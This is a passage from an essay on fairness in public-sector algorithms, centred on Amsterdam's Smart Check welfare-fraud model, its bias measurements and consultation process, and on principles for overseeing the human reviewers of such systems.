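An agency could ask a panel what counts as fair. Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation that studied DUO, convenes independent commissions to advise on difficult cases, and one of them considered risk profiles for checking people on welfare. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the commission concluded that public bodies should profile welfare recipients only under strictly defined conditions, and only if the systems avoid protected characteristics such as gender.

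A panel can work much faster than a court and does not need a victim to come forward. It can publish its reasoning, so a city council knows what it is accepting or rejecting. But Amnesty International, digital rights campaigners and some welfare recipients looked at the same scandals and concluded that the public sector should not use AI for such decisions at all. Both positions are reasonable, and expertise in statistics or law doesn't settle which is right. Whoever appoints the panel can therefore influence its verdict by choosing its members.

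Conditions set in advance also can't guarantee a fair result. Hilde Weerts, who co-wrote the earlier study of EU discrimination law, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to completely rule out discrimination by an algorithm, partly because you can only really establish it after it has happened. Amsterdam ran into this problem with a system that used neither gender nor nationality.

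### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. The final version used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels on these cases were open to subjective interpretation.

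The city had to decide what would count as a fair model. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published results for the original model that show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
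| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Officials chose the measure in the second row, the "false positive share". They reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so each group should carry an equal part of that burden. They rejected the measure in the last row because it captured how efficient the model's predictions were, not how the model affected vulnerable groups.

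That is a clear public reason, which is more than many agencies give, but it doesn't address a weakness in the measure. According to the city's labels, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the city would have called it fair. Yet among applicants with nothing to investigate, a non-Dutch person would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person. An official who thought about the individual applicant instead of the group might have chosen the third row.

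The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials first presented the project in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data in this way. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued the experiment.

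In the first test on real applications, in May 2022, the system was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

The team then weighted some training examples more heavily, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were at a greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

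In the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement employee then checked its labels, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model now had the same kinds of bias that the city had found in its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening by then, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

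Accounts differ on whether the model was at least more efficient. According to the city's page, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding the right cases. Both agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, so Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The elected city council agreed the following April.

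Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured. It promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Ending the project protected applicants from the model's bias but left them exposed to the caseworkers' bias, which nobody had decided was acceptable.

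### What the consultation could justify

The city consulted benefit recipients, but they rejected the whole project. Did the consultation still make the city's standard legitimate? Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported it. That is a fair description of the council, but the council's opposition counts against the consultation only if the purpose was to obtain consent.

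There is a good argument that the council should not have had a veto. Residents had not elected its members, and taxpayers and other claimants also have an interest in how the city checks applications. If every group under scrutiny could block the checks, the city could hardly check anyone. The people being checked are entitled to a serious answer to their objections, but not necessarily to make the final decision.

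This argument depends on someone with a mandate overruling them publicly and giving reasons. In Amsterdam, officials went ahead on their own. The elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. She later listed questions, including "What is bias?", that the city had never settled as policy.

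The consultation gave the removal of age some legitimacy, because the city changed its model in response to an argument the recipients made. It could give much less legitimacy to equalising the false positive share between groups, because someone who believes that the city should not score applicants at all has not agreed to how it distributes the errors. The decision to stop was more legitimate by all three tests. Elected members took part, they had the evaluation and an extra technical session first, and the result was what the people affected had asked for two years earlier.

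A city that repeats the exercise could separate the two questions. It could first ask its elected council, with advice from recipients, whether to use a model and what evidence would lead the city to stop using it. The city would ask which errors matter most only if the council said yes, and would then apply the same measure to its caseworkers. De Zwart suggested a different project, an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

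### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Even if a legitimate body sets the standard, the people who apply it can be incompetent, prejudiced or under pressure. Laux (2023) takes up this problem in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Democracies don't simply trust officials to behave well. They hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions, and people can trust the system more because it allows for bad officials. Laux proposes to treat the human overseers of AI in the same way, and sets out six principles. In the benefits agency, they might work as follows:

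- **Justification:** reviewers give reasons for their decisions.
- **Periodical mandates:** a reviewer's appointment ends after a fixed time unless the agency renews it.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide the cases with the gravest consequences.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the office that sets the standard does not also judge whether reviewers meet it.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can take a decision to court, and someone has to answer for it.
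- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Laux argues from democratic theory, so the principles still need testing. Some evidence suggests how they could go wrong. In Poland, counsellors had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the computer, which discouraged them from disagreeing. Collective decisions add little if everyone makes the same mistakes. Limited terms remove experienced staff, but experience did not make the Sydney passport officers more accurate, so an agency could reasonably tie renewal to a test.

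The principles constrain the people who apply a standard but don't specify what the standard should be. They would be just as useful for the people who write it. JTC 21 already makes decisions collectively, but the Ombudsman's inquiry shows that it needs to be more transparent.

### Telling disagreement from inconsistency

Two reviewers who answer a question differently may both be doing their job well if no one with authority has decided it. An agency will punish honest judgement if it counts every difference between reviewers as an error, though it will miss carelessness and prejudice if it excuses every difference as a matter of opinion.

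Repeating cases can help to separate a settled view from chance. Suppose a caseworker overrides 60% of the refusals based on address gaps, and months later the agency gives her 50 of the files again with the names and other identifying details changed. Someone who decided at random, with a 60% chance of an override each time, would make the same decision twice in about 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), or 26 of the 50. If the caseworker repeats 47 of her decisions, she has a settled view, even if her colleagues reject it. If she repeats only 27, her decisions are little more consistent than chance.

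Caseworkers' recorded reasons show what they consider fair. One may write that people who have moved between countries can't be expected to produce every old address, while another writes that the rule applies to everyone. They disagree about a principle, and training them in how the system works won't resolve that. But if both write that a landlord's letter is enough to explain a gap, and one of them accepts such letters only from native-born claimants, she is breaking her own rule. The agency can establish this without first deciding which rule is best.

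Reasons are weaker evidence if reviewers write them to fit a decision they have already made. An agency can check for this by giving a reviewer the same file again with one detail changed. If a caseworker says she refused a claim because there was no landlord's letter, her decision should change when the file includes one.

Appeals can settle disagreements about principle. Suppose a tribunal rules that the agency may not refuse a claim over a gap in the claimant's address history without asking for an explanation. From that day, a caseworker who confirms such a refusal has missed a faulty output, and the agency can plant similar files to calculate a hit rate, the share of these faulty refusals that caseworkers catch. Applying the ruling to a caseworker's earlier scores would be unfair, since she could not have known which view would prevail.

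Few wrongly refused claimants appeal, so the agency shouldn't wait for appeals. It could identify the questions on which its caseworkers consistently disagree and send a few typical files to an independent panel. The panel would publish an interim answer, which claimants could still challenge in court. The agency should also keep a record of the reasoning of caseworkers whose view the panel rejected, because a higher court may later decide that they were right.
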